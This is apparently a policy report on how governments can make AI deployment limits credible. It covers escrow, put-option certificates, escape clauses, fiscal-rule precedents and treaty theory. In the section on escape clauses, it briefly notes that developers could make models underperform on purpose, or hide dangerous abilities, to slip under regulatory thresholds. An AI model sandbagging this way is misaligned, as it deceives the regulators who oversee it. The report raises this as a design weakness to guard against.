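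Delegating a decision can be worthwhile even if the body can later be abolished. Investors believed in the Bank of England's independence in 1997 although Parliament could have ended it with an ordinary vote. They probably expected borrowing costs to rise immediately if a government tried. A government that closed an AI regulator would not face such a quick penalty from any market, so the penalty would have to come from voters or from an arrangement made in advance.

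## Penalties, bonds and escrow

A government that expects little punishment from voters or markets for relaxing an AI limit can arrange a punishment in advance. It can deposit assets that it would forfeit if it relaxed the limit, sell investors a claim against itself, or help create companies that would fight to keep the limit. Most of these devices come from climate policy and international relations. Patell and Guest applied several of them to AI, but only to promises between states.

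### Four kinds of costly signal

A state may do something expensive to convince others that it will keep its promise. Patell and Guest classify such actions by when the state pays and whether its later conduct changes the amount, using a scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the pledge | A public promise, which puts its reputation at risk |
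| Sunk costs | At once | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Maintaining a military base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover what it paid | A deposit in escrow |

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter. A state that builds shelters recovers some of the expense if it goes to war, because it suffers smaller losses. In Patell and Guest's version, the state instead recovers its money by showing restraint.

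On one view, sunk costs, which a government pays up front, can't show a rival whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival will attack unless the United States makes some expensive gesture, and that the war would cost the United States 10. A restrained American government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 40, because it would also gain 30 later by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that a restrained one would, and the rival would learn nothing from it. Installment costs, which are paid over time, fail for the same reason. If an aggressive government must pay them whatever it does, it will accept them in order to avoid war now and dominate later.

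Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the government will want to do later. Under the condition given earlier, a loss of 30 or more for breaking the pledge would deter even an aggressive government. Both kinds of government make the pledge, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. In a variant of Patell and Guest's model, the pledge reveals intentions, but only if the loss is at least 40 and an aggressive government prefers immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

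The case against sunk costs is weaker for a domestic deployment limit, because it assumes that an insincere government gains more than a sincere one from being believed. A government that means to enforce a testing rule will get much more use from an expensive laboratory than one that plans to drop the rule next year, so building the laboratory is some evidence of sincerity. It is poor evidence if ministers wanted the laboratory anyway for national security, or wanted to look strict before an election. Nor is it evidence of what the next government will intend.

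### How escrow would work

Patell and Guest propose that the United States transfer money or other assets to an independent third party. The United States would lose the assets if it broke its promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and would otherwise get them back. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

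One difficulty is deciding when to return the assets. If the United States gets them back on a fixed date, or when its AI reaches a certain level, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest delaying repayment until well after the United States reaches that level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. The United States could instead keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. It would never need to take them back, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. American companies already plan to use large data centres in Abu Dhabi, but no agreement requires those chips to be forfeited if Washington breaks a promise. A host that hopes to buy more American chips might also hesitate to seize those it has.

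Setting the size of the deposit is harder, because a small one won't deter an aggressive government and a large one may be politically impossible. The power shift described earlier would also shrink any fixed deposit relative to the economy. A deposit of $320 billion is about 1 per cent of current American output, but would be 0.1 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

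An aggressive United States might also take the assets back by force. The third party could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, since the United States would then have to strike the rival and the third party at the same time.

A domestic deployment limit avoids some of these problems. The gain from relaxing it is normally far smaller than world dominance, and the government can get its deposit back on the day the limit expires. But if the holder is subject to the government's laws, the government can recover the deposit by passing a law instead of using force. A foreign holder would be safer, though legislators may refuse to send public money abroad to secure a limit on software.

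Someone must also decide whether the government has broken its promise. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of a nearly automatic penalty. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies couldn't stop the sanctions from returning on their own. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. An escrow agreement for an AI limit could likewise require the government to forfeit its deposit unless a panel found within 30 days that no breach had occurred. The larger the deposit, the more assurance the government would want that nobody could use false evidence to make it forfeit the money.

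### Carbon prices and put options

Governments that put a price on carbon emissions face a similar temptation to relax their policy. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) attributes this to three things: governments have multiple objectives, energy investments can't be reversed, and governments can go back on promised taxes or permits. According to a related working paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), a high carbon tax would persuade companies to build low-carbon plants, but once the plants exist, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win votes. Companies foresee the cut, so they don't build the plants.

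Hirth points out that the best tax really is lower once companies have invested, because they can no longer easily change their equipment. A tax then does less to reduce emissions and more to reduce energy use. Similarly, if companies have already made their AI systems safer in response to a limit, it may have provided much of its benefit by the time the government considers relaxing it.

*From Review to Reality* (Helm, 2006) accused the British government of failing to honour its commitment to a level and stable playing field for energy investors. A clearer example is the minimum carbon price for power stations that Britain announced in 2011, which would begin in 2013 and reach £30 a tonne by 2020. In 2014, one year into the scheme, the government froze the tax meant to raise the price to that level.

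Helm and colleagues proposed an independent energy or carbon agency, modeled on central banks. Ismer and Neuhoff (2006), in *Commitments through Financial Options*, think such an agency would help but not be enough, because a government may change its institutions during the long life of a low-carbon investment. They want the government to owe investors money if the carbon price falls.

Their scheme requires a market in which companies buy an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The government sells put options, each of which lets its owner sell the government one allowance at a fixed price. In their example, the United States promises to keep the carbon price at $20 or more and sells 100 million options that last five years. If the price falls to $11, the owners buy allowances at that price and sell them to the government for $20. The government pays out $2 billion but earned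 $1.1 billion by auctioning the allowances, so it loses $0.9 billion and the owners gain the same amount. It can avoid the loss by issuing fewer allowances, which keeps the price up as it promised.

The options also support the price directly. Owners must buy allowances before they can exercise their options, and this demand pushes the price back up. If the government has sold enough options, the price can't stay below $20.

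Ismer and Neuhoff anticipate several ways in which a government might escape:

- It could abolish the allowance market. The contract would then treat the price as zero, and owners would receive the full $20.
- It could cancel the options by law. European and American law generally require compensation for property that the state takes. But the usual measure is market value, which would be close to zero if everyone had trusted the government, so the contract should state the compensation in advance.
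- It could refuse to pay. The contract would send disputes to international arbitrators and waive the state's immunity in foreign courts.
- It could secretly buy back the options while they were cheap. The contract could make such purchases invalid and let the sellers keep the money.

Ismer and Neuhoff prefer options to escrow mainly because an option's owner wants the money and will claim it without asking any state's permission. An escrow trustee holds the deposit for others and can't resist if the states that appointed it decide to forgive a breach. Ismer and Neuhoff warn about penalties that need a further vote, citing the EU's budget rules, under which governments had never collected a fine for an excessive deficit. Escrow also requires a government to find cash at the start, whereas selling options brings in a little money.

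Governments have since adopted related devices. In 2024 Germany awarded its first carbon contracts for difference, which compensate companies for certain low-carbon projects if the carbon price is below an agreed level. They show that a government will accept this type of liability, though Germany's purpose was to subsidise particular factories. In 2022 Chile sold $2 billion of bonds on which it must pay up to 0.25 percentage points more interest if it misses its climate targets. That is a real penalty, but it is at most $5 million a year.

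### A hypothetical version for AI

A government could adapt the put option to protect a deployment limit. The design and numbers below are invented. Suppose the United States forbids, for five years, the release of frontier models without an approved safety case. It sells 100 million certificates, each paying its owner $100 if the government relaxes the rule before it expires, so relaxing it would cost the government $10 billion. If investors see a 10 per cent chance of relaxation, they will pay about $10 for each certificate, ignoring interest, and the sale will raise $1 billion. The market price would also give companies a public estimate of how likely the rule is to last, which would help them decide whether to prepare for it.

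If the Congressional Budget Office is right about growth, delaying all AI by one year would cost the federal government $5.6 billion in revenue, which is less than the $10 billion penalty. In the Yale researchers' boom scenario, the delay would cost $54 billion, much more than the penalty. The contract could tie the payment to frontier developers' revenue. If that revenue had quadrupled by the time of the breach, each certificate would pay $400 and the government would owe $40 billion, which still might not be enough to deter a breach.

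Ismer and Neuhoff expect lax enforcement to lower the carbon price, because companies that can emit without allowances will stop buying them. No single number would show that a government had relaxed its limits on AI, so the contract would have to list the events that require payment, such as a repeal, a delay, a narrower definition or a waiver. It would also have to cover non-enforcement, perhaps by requiring payment if a company released an unapproved model and the government did nothing for 60 days. The contract would have to rely on arbitrators with access to the companies' records, and they might not notice if a regulator approved worthless safety cases.

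The choice of owner matters as much as the amount. In the earlier example, a developer waived the penalty because it wanted the limit relaxed. The table shows four possible owners of certificates that would pay $200 million. The last column assumes that each is the only owner and knows that the government will relax the rule only if the owner waives its claim. All figures are in millions of dollars.

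| Owner | Effect of relaxation on its business | Effect including the $200 million | Payment it needs to waive the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that wants an early release | +500 | +700 | None |
| Pension fund | 0 | +200 | Any amount |
| Company that tests models | −50 | +150 | More than 50 |
| Developer that has invested in compliance | −300 | −100 | More than 300 |

The penalty has its full force only if it is owed to the developer that has invested in compliance. That developer would demand more than $300 million to waive its claim, so the government would do better to pay the $200 million penalty. The pension fund would waive its claim for almost nothing.

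The certificates also give some owners a reason to want the breach they are supposed to prevent. If the government relaxed the rule, the testing company would lose $50 million of business but come out $150 million ahead after payment, so it might stop defending the rule or even lobby against it. To avoid this, the government could give each company a claim smaller than its expected loss. But if only five developers would lose $300 million each, and each received a claim of $200 million, the total penalty would be $1 billion, too small to outweigh even the $5.6 billion of lost revenue.

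The government could instead spread $10 billion of certificates among millions of small investors, none of whom would own enough to make lobbying worthwhile. If they learned of a plan to buy up the certificates, most would hold out for nearly $100, because they would expect others to sell and the limits to be relaxed. A secret buyer might still acquire them for about $10 each and escape a $10 billion penalty for not much more than $1 billion. The contract would therefore need to ban purchases by the government and by developers, limit how many certificates anyone could own, and require public disclosure of large owners.

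Even with a well-designed certificate, as with escrow, taxpayers would provide the money, so after a breach the public would lose the protection of the limit and pay $10 billion as well. As in Winstar, the politicians responsible might have left office before the government paid.

### Companies that lose from relaxation

A government can also design a rule so that some companies would lose business if it were repealed. By 2018, for example, American electricity companies had spent more than $18 billion complying with limits on mercury from power stations, and they asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the limits. Many were recovering the cost through regulated electricity prices and feared that weaker limits would let opponents challenge those charges. In 2020 the agency withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but left the limits in place.

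Money already spent on complying with a rule doesn't by itself give a company a reason to defend it. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on testing facilities and pays another $10 million a year to run them. Repealing the rule would save the $10 million a year but wouldn't return the $100 million, so the developer will defend the rule only if it would otherwise lose more than $10 million a year to competitors that skip the tests. Companies are therefore more likely to defend a rule that requires a large investment at the start and little afterwards than one that costs the same every year.

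This approach suits frontier AI less well than power stations, because a chimney filter lasts for decades, while a developer may need a new safety case for each model. The developer therefore quickly loses its advantage over less careful competitors unless it can reuse its facilities and staff.

Auditors, testing companies and insurers have a steadier interest in keeping the limit, because some of their income depends on it. California's process for validating AI auditors and Illinois's required audits may help create such an industry. It would be the kind of small, organised group that usually wins in Olson's theory, and it would defend the limit. But auditors would defend a useless audit as readily as a useful one, and large developers may support an expensive rule mainly because new competitors can't afford it. A government that creates defenders for its limits will therefore also find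 mistaken limits harder to remove.

### A model of voluntary pledges

Sanctions can also support promises that developers make to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such promises using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies of more successful players.

In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. In every round each developer works either safely, at some cost, or unsafely, at no cost and *s* times as fast. If a developer wins by working unsafely, a disaster may destroy everything it has gained, with probability *p*. When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if

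*s*(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* < 1 − 1/*s*.

But unsafe work spreads through the population whenever *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*), because each developer is tempted to outrun a safe competitor. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When *p* is between them, developers would all do better by working safely, but most work unsafely.

Punishing all unsafe work can solve this problem, but it also discourages risk-taking below 33 per cent, where it is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge. A pledge takes effect only if both developers in a pair make it. If one of them cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that refuse to pledge face no punishment, but they gain little by refusing, because developers that pledge will work safely only with partners that also pledge.

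In simulations, this arrangement left risk-taking common where the risk was low and made safe work much more common between the two thresholds. Its success depended on effective punishment. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers survived despite breaking their pledge to work safely.

The model assumes that a disaster destroys the developer's own gains but harms no one else, which is a serious limitation for frontier AI. Only under this assumption can a 30 per cent chance of disaster count as acceptable. If a disaster also caused the public harm worth ten times the prize, the 33 per cent threshold would fall to about 3 per cent. Developers that refused to pledge could then do enormous damage without breaking any promise.

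Han and colleagues also assume that the institution always detects and punishes cheats. A government under pressure may not do so, so the model can't show how a government would bind itself. The model covers races between two developers, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more. It is most relevant to agreements such as the White House Accord, which has pledges but no stated punishment for breaking them.

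### What governments have tried for AI

No government is publicly known to have put money, chips or other assets in escrow to protect an AI limit, or to have sold options or bonds that would penalise it for relaxing one. Governments have tied their hands only weakly, by making public promises that put their reputations at risk. Britain and the United States have also paid sunk and installment costs by founding testing institutes and funding them each year, though neither designed these payments as a signal. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act include fines for companies, but neither law penalises a government for weakening it.

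## Escape clauses, triggers and the case for flexibility

Governments may have good reasons not to penalise themselves for weakening AI limits. A limit that made sense one year can be useless or harmful the next, and a government that has attached penalties to changing it must then accept a penalty to correct its own mistake. Economists have studied how to write rules that allow for new information without inviting abuse. Most of the practical evidence comes from limits on government borrowing, so applying it to AI is an inference.

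### The case against binding

AI changes faster than legislatures can write rules for it. Leicht's 2025 essay *A Moving Target* uses the EU's AI Act as an example. The Act's drafters began with rules for deployed systems, then added rules for general-purpose models at the last minute. These included a threshold on training computation, which soon became outdated for the reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan give. Leicht admits that he couldn't give the US government a very strong answer if it asked him for an ideal AI law.

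He also doubts that governments can predict the next change. The best chips suit almost any kind of AI, so governments can't tell much from chip purchases about what the buyers will build. Statistics on jobs and growth are more informative but may arrive too late if a new method suddenly makes models much more capable.

A second argument is that limits deprive people of useful products. If a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by six months would mean that 500 people die whom it could have saved, and nobody would know who they were. The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, lists better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields among the benefits of AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that so many people stand to gain that no administration could sustain limits on AI development indefinitely.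 He adds that countries tend to abandon international promises once keeping them becomes expensive, as many did with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

There is also a democratic objection. Voters in 2030 will know more about AI than the legislators of 2026 do, and it seems wrong to stop them from choosing a different policy.

Koonin argues against limits on developing AI, and he accepts that governments can regulate how people use it within their borders. But he also opposes making safety tests a condition of release, because he thinks no test can cover so many risks and uses. He would rather have frontier companies keep detailed records that officials can inspect. His point about benefits arguably counts even more against deployment limits, since most people benefit from a model only once they can use it. If he is right about public impatience, a promise alone won't keep limits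 on AI in place, and a government that wants to keep them will need a stronger commitment. A large and lasting majority against the limits could probably overturn even a strong commitment, and perhaps should be able to.

Uncertainty about AI is a reason both to avoid permanent rules and to keep the option of acting. Leicht himself opposes a ban on regulation because governments might need to respond quickly at any time. He supports immediate rules on transparency, whistleblowers and outside testing, which don't depend on how the next models work. A temporary limit also keeps more options open than an early release, because a government can lift the limit later but can't recall published weights.

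The democratic objection is strongest against limits that no later majority can change, and few people propose those for AI. Voters also lose control when a minister quietly waives a limit they supported. Requiring the legislature to vote publicly on any relaxation restrains the minister and still lets voters change course.

### How much discretion to leave

Discretion lets a government use new information, but it also lets the government give in to temptation. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analysed this trade-off mathematically. Their main example is a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend, and they apply the same mathematics to a government under a constitution. Citizens value public spending g and private consumption c according to

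θU(g) + W(c),

where θ measures how useful public spending turns out to be, and U and W convert spending into welfare. The government instead maximises θU(g)/β + W(c), with β less than 1, so it always wants to spend more than citizens would choose. Only the government learns θ. If outsiders could verify θ, the constitution could set the right level of spending for every situation and remove the temptation. Because they can't, any freedom to respond to θ is also freedom to overspend.

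Amador and colleagues proved that the best rule always includes a cap on spending. Above some level, spending would exceed what citizens want even in the most extreme situation, so they gain nothing from giving the government discretion beyond that level. Under a condition on how likely the different values of θ are, the best rule is a cap and nothing else.

To apply this to AI with an invented example, suppose a government chooses how widely people may use frontier models, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The best level for the public is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the government learns what it is. The government prefers a level higher than the best one by b, its bias. The public's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen level and the best one. The table gives the average loss in thousandths.

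| Bias, b | Full discretion | No discretion (level fixed at 0.5) | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 83 | 8.7 (cap at 0.9) |
| 0.25 | 52 | 83 | 42 (cap at 0.75) |
| 0.4 | 117 | 83 | 75 (cap at 0.6) |

When the bias is small, binding the government achieves almost nothing, and fixing the level in advance does serious harm. When the bias reaches 0.5, the best rule leaves the government no discretion. People who disagree about binding governments on AI may therefore disagree mainly about how biased ministers are and how much they will learn.

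An escape clause can improve on a cap if someone can check the government's claims. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a government that can submit to an expensive audit that always reveals the truth. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the government act freely up to a threshold and go further only after an audit. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in world trade rules, which let governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but require them to verify their circumstances before exceeding it.

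In the AI example, suppose that after an audit the government must adopt the level that is best for the public. It will then request an audit only when that level is above the cap. If the bias is 0.25 and each audit adds 10 thousandths to the public's loss, the best cap falls from 0.75 to 0.1, and the average loss falls from 42 thousandths to about 9. The cap can be much stricter because a government with a good reason to exceed it can prove its case. If each audit adds more than about 50 thousandths, the public does better with a cap and no escape clause. For frontier AI, audits may be expensive and their findings may be wrong.

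A rule can also discourage misuse by making discretion wasteful. *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) shows that when only two situations are possible, the best rule sometimes has to destroy resources for this purpose, correcting an earlier conclusion by Amador and colleagues that it never does. A compulsory waiting period before governments could relax a limit would be wasteful in a similar way, since everyone would lose time without anyone gaining it.

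### What fiscal rules show

About a hundred countries have rules that limit government deficits, debt or spending. EU countries promised to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and debt below 60 per cent, with fines for euro members that persistently ran excessive deficits. France and Germany exceeded the deficit limit from 2002. The European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to fines, but on 25 November 2003 the finance ministers' vote fell short of the required majority, according to the European Court of Justice. The ministers suspended the procedure instead.

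The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the court annulled the suspension because ministers couldn't replace the treaty's procedure with one of their own, as Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) reports. But it also held that ministers had been entitled to ignore the Commission's recommendation, according to Arab News' *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that ministers therefore still made the final decision on fines. They had little reason to be strict, since any of them might need leniency next.

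In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule, so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers blocked it. The first real test came in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had not cut their deficits enough and risked fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP. The Commission itself proposed fines of zero, citing the difficult economy and both governments' promises of reform, and the ministers agreed. Portugal's deficit fell below 3 per cent that year and Spain's by 2018, so leniency may have been sensible. But other governments also learned that the Commission might cancel a fine even when ministers could no longer easily block one.

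Germany's constitutional "debt brake", adopted in 2009, limits the federal government's deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP after adjusting for the economic cycle. Halac and Yared note that the earlier rule had allowed extra borrowing for any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The new escape clause covers only natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve any use of the clause, together with a plan to repay the debt.

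Parliament used the clause to suspend the limit in 2020, during the pandemic, and let the government borrow heavily. The next government moved €60 billion of unused emergency borrowing into a climate fund. In November 2023 the constitutional court annulled the transfer, partly because the government hadn't adequately explained how the spending would help the country recover from the pandemic. The court also held that the government couldn't save emergency borrowing rights for later years. The clause let the government respond to a real emergency, and opposition members of parliament were able to stop a doubtful extension of it because they could go to court and the judges could strike down a budget law.

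In March 2025 both houses of Germany's parliament amended the debt brake by two-thirds majorities. The amendment exempted defence and related security spending above 1 per cent of GDP, created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit, and let the states run small deficits. The outgoing parliament passed it before the newly elected members took their seats, because the far-right and far-left parties would hold more than a third of the new parliament and could block it. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor, had defended the debt brake during the election campaign.

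The test given earlier was whether the people who made the promise would have approved of the change if they had known what the government knows now. The defence exemption is arguably a correction by that test, since its supporters could point to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and new doubts about American protection. The infrastructure fund is harder to defend as a correction because Germans had known for years that their bridges and railways were decaying. The need for a two-thirds majority did force concessions, including €100 billion for climate spending that the Greens demanded.

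Many countries also have fiscal councils, independent bodies that prepare or check budget forecasts. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found that euro-area governments in breach of the deficit limit tended to publish forecasts that were too optimistic, and that independent forecasts reduced this bias. But most councils can only publish their views. Hungary's government removed its council's staff after the council criticised the government's plans in 2010. In 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from its own council. Its borrowing costs jumped, and it withdrew most of the cuts within weeks. A government that ignored an AI council would not face similar pressure from a market.

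Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2015) studied national fiscal rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments complied with them only about half the time. Budgets still moved towards the limits after countries adopted the rules, so a rule may influence a government that doesn't fully obey it.

It is hard to tell how much of this movement the rules caused, because countries that already dislike deficits are more likely to adopt a rule. Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud (2019) found that the link between having a rule and running smaller deficits disappeared once they accounted for this selection, although well-designed rules still seemed to help. The same problem will affect comparisons of AI laws. If countries where voters fear AI adopt the strictest limits and keep them, that fear may explain why the limits last better than their legal design does.

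Theory also suggests that the EU's penalties were poorly designed. Halac and Yared (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, examined rules whose penalties can't exceed a certain size. Under a condition on the likelihood of different shocks, the best rule imposes the largest possible penalty for any breach. The EU instead used a series of warnings that could lead to a small fine, which officials could cancel.

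### An escape clause for a deployment limit

The German experience suggests that ministers should be able to request an exception to an AI limit but not grant one alone. Because a legislature may take too long in an emergency, an independent panel could make the first decision. The legislature could then decide whether to extend the exception. Ministers should have to show that the emergency is real and that the model being exempted would help with it. The German government failed to show a similar connection in 2023.

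Writing the conditions in advance is difficult. Leicht criticises laws that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Companies can't plan if an expert panel decides when that has happened, and if the law relies on a test score, a developer can make its model underperform to stay below the threshold. Legislators also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. An escape clause is somewhat harder to cheat, because the developer has to show that its model is good at something useful, which is harder than hiding an ability. But the developer could still hide dangerous abilities to make the exception look safe.

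Relaxations should expire, or an emergency can become a permanent excuse. The EU suspended its budget limits in March 2020 and, after extensions, restored them only at the end of 2023. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2012) shows that, in its model, even the best rule lets a severe shock weaken discipline in later periods, and a series of such shocks can leave a government with as much debt as it can carry. An expiry date works only if someone can end access to the AI model, so the exception should let people use it on the developer's servers but never let the developer publish its weights.

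Tightening a limit should usually be easier than loosening it, because people can recover from a short delay more easily than from the release of a dangerous model. But developers need protection from arbitrary restrictions like those of June 2026. An emergency restriction could take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the panel confirmed it and gave reasons.

The law also needs a default in case technical standards are late, as they were for the EU's AI Act. If companies can release anything until a standard exists, those that dislike the limit gain from delaying the standard. If they can release nothing, officials can impose a ban by never finishing the standard. A simple interim standard in the statute, such as a test by an approved outside evaluator and a limited release for the first three months, would reduce both incentives to delay. It would be crude, but companies would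 know what to prepare for.

A clause that combined these choices might read as follows:

1. A minister may request an exception for a serious event that neither the government nor the developer caused or could reasonably have prepared for.
2. The request must name the model, its users and its purpose, and explain why a system already on the market wouldn't be enough.
3. An independent panel with access to the model must answer within 72 hours and publish its reasons within a week.
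4. An exception gives the named users access through the developer's servers.
5. It ends after 60 days, and each extension of up to 60 days needs a recorded vote in the legislature.
6. If the panel misses its deadline, the users get access for seven days only.

Suppose a new virus is killing thousands of people a week. A developer has a model that is unusually good at designing antiviral drugs, but evaluators haven't finished checking whether it could also help someone make a biological weapon. The health minister requests access for 20 named laboratories. The panel confirms the outbreak with the public health agency, compares the model with existing systems on a few drug-design problems, and approves the request on the second day. The laboratories use the model under supervision while the evaluation continues. After 60 days the legislature can extend access if the model has proved useful.

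Now suppose a foreign competitor releases an impressive model a month before the developer plans to sell shares to the public. The economy minister declares a threat to national competitiveness and requests permission for a general release. The request fails because the developer could have prepared for a competitor's product, and because a general release wouldn't be limited to a list of named users.

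A cleverer minister might say that criminals are using the foreign model to attack hospitals, and that hospital security staff need the domestic model to defend against them. If this is true, the panel should let those staff use it. The developer would gain some publicity but not the general release it wanted. A clause that limits what an exception permits can therefore be useful even when the panel misjudges the motive for the request.

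This protection matters because a fairly accurate panel can still approve many pretexts. Suppose ministers make ten requests, two genuine and eight pretexts, and the panel approves 90 per cent of genuine requests and 20 per cent of pretexts. On average it will approve 1.8 genuine requests and 1.6 pretexts, so nearly half of all exceptions will be undeserved. A legislature could still repeal the clause, so the clause would also need the kinds of penalty and outside veto described earlier.

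### Promising both a risk cap and a deadline

A government may promise the public that AI risk will stay below a fixed level and promise companies that safety rules won't delay them beyond a fixed date. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The paper is about the pace of development, but the same problem arises if a deployment limit is meant to last until there is safety evidence and also has a promised end date.

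In Gan's model, a company divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month, is

[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast that capability improves. h(F) is the danger of running a model at that level, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard.

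The numbers come mainly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Without regulation, AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. The government wants to keep three companies' combined hazard below 0.0492 a month and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so the advance can take at most 30 months.

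Without any safety knowledge (S = 0), just running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company needs S to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. If it devoted all its computing power to safety research, S would grow by at most 0.236a per month, where a is the productivity of that research relative to the scenario's assumption. Reaching 4.05 would then take at least 17.2/a months, which is within 30 months only if a is at least 0.57. If a is lower, no rule can satisfy both promises.

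Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity, a, is at least 0.69. The company does only safety research for a year and then repeats its original development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety. When a is 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

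Better evidence about safety research would reduce the value that customers lose because of the promises. If the government could rule out safety research being less productive than the scenario assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

If safety research proves less productive than the government assumed, the government cannot keep both its risk ceiling and its schedule. A rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling causes a 25-month delay if productivity is half the assumed level and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter. A rule that fixes the shares of computing power preserves the schedule but lets the risk vary. In one version, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing,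 because the company runs dangerous models for longer.

These figures illustrate one scenario and are not estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of only 5 to 10 per cent. But a lower starting risk leaves the two productivity thresholds unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion. The plan also depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the assumed productivity is too low for the plan to work.

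Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule, that the regulator sticks to the rule it announced, and that assessors can measure the hazard. The first assumption matters most for a government trying to bind itself. A company that had to turn away its customers for 30 months would have a powerful reason to cheat or lobby, and its government would have to explain the lost services and tax revenue to voters. Even if the company obeys, the two promises can't both hold when productivity is below 0.57, so a government that can't rule that out shouldn't make both.

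A government that commits to both a deadline for allowing deployment and a ceiling on risk should state in advance which one it will relax if it can't meet both. Otherwise it would have to decide once companies had finished models to sell and rivals were catching up, and it would probably raise the ceiling. An escape clause could instead extend the deadline by six months each time an independent body found that safety research had fallen behind.

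## Agreements between governments and the time left to respond

A government may relax an AI limit because it fears that a rival country will get ahead. If both countries accept the same limit, neither has to fall behind, but no court can make a powerful state comply. The agreement lasts only if each government prefers to keep it and would discover a secret breach in time to respond. Most of the theory about such agreements comes from work on environmental treaties and nuclear arms control. Writers who have applied it to AI mainly discuss limits on developing models, so applying it to deployment limits means extending their arguments.

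### Treaties that enforce themselves

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties can survive without a world government to enforce them. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. A self-enforcing treaty can still achieve little, because as few as three countries may want to belong. To attract more, it has to change what countries gain from taking part.

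The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and later had to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As a made-up example, suppose there are ten countries, and a phase-out costs each country that takes part 5 but brings a benefit of 1 to all ten. Everyone gains if all ten take part, but each would rather leave it to the others, because its own phase-out costs it a net 4. Now suppose that trade with each other country is worth 1, and that members and non-members don't trade with each other. If seven of the other nine countries have joined, a country that joins gains seven trading partners and loses two. Its net gain from trade is 5, which is more than the net cost of 4, so it joins. If only six have joined,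 the net gain from trade is 3, so the country stays out.

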